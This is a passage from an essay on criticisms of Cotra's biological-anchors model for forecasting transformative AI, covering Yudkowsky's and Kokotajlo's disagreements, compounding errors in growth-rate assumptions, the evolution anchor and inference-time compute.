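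Yudkowsky makes a similar criticism of the framework itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has said that he replaced each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet with one he found more plausible and got a median of around 2030. He mainly lowered the 2020 compute requirement, and worried that it would also fall faster than Cotra projected. Yudkowsky asked why people don't just admit that the intuition comes first, if the same method gives 2030 or 2050 equally well. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, but agreed that they still play a central part.

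Yudkowsky is right that the framework puts few limits on the answer. The approximation gives dates from 2031 to 2070, depending on the assumptions about algorithms and compute. But evidence can correct some of these assumptions better than others. Researchers have measured algorithmic progress many times since 2020, and their estimates have moved towards faster progress, so a forecaster who keeps Cotra's rate now has to argue that little of the measured progress carries over to TAI. Nobody has been able to measure the compute requirement for TAI in the same way, and Kokotajlo's and Crox's early dates both rely on lowering it.

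### Objections to the method

Other critics think that correcting the inputs misses the point. Estimates that multiply several rough guesses often work, because errors of a factor of two in each guess partly cancel. They fail when one guess concerns something nobody understands. Growth rates are especially dangerous, because their errors compound. Growth of 35% a year and growth of 200% a year lead to results that differ by a factor of 2.2 after one year and about 3,000 after ten.

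The same critics object to the evolution anchor, which consists mostly of computation by tiny worms. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that the forecast barely changes if only the medium-horizon anchor remains. He is right that the change is small, from 2048 with all the anchors to 2044 with that one alone. But an average close to its middle value is weak evidence that the middle value is correct. If the reasoning behind the outer anchors was poor, the medium-horizon anchor needs its own justification.

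Yudkowsky originally objected that researchers would find a new paradigm before the old one succeeded. Alexander credits him with reasoning that either deep learning would succeed quickly or people would look for something better, and that either way transformative AI would arrive before 2050. Alexander thinks that deep learning did succeed quickly, and that Yudkowsky was therefore right about the date even though the new paradigm he expected didn't arrive.

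One critic disagrees with the retrospective about the paradigm. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier model in the series used about a hundred times as much as its predecessor. The critic argues that much of the recent progress came from models that use more compute while answering, and that this is the kind of change in how performance grows with compute that Yudkowsky had in mind. One reply was that such compute soon costs more than hiring a person, so it gave developers a one-time gain of about two years without changing the long-run trend.

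If the critic is right, part of the problem is that Cotra's model counts only training compute. A method that gets more out of a trained model by letting it reason for longer would look like a sudden fall in the compute requirement, and raising the yearly rate to 200% would not capture that.
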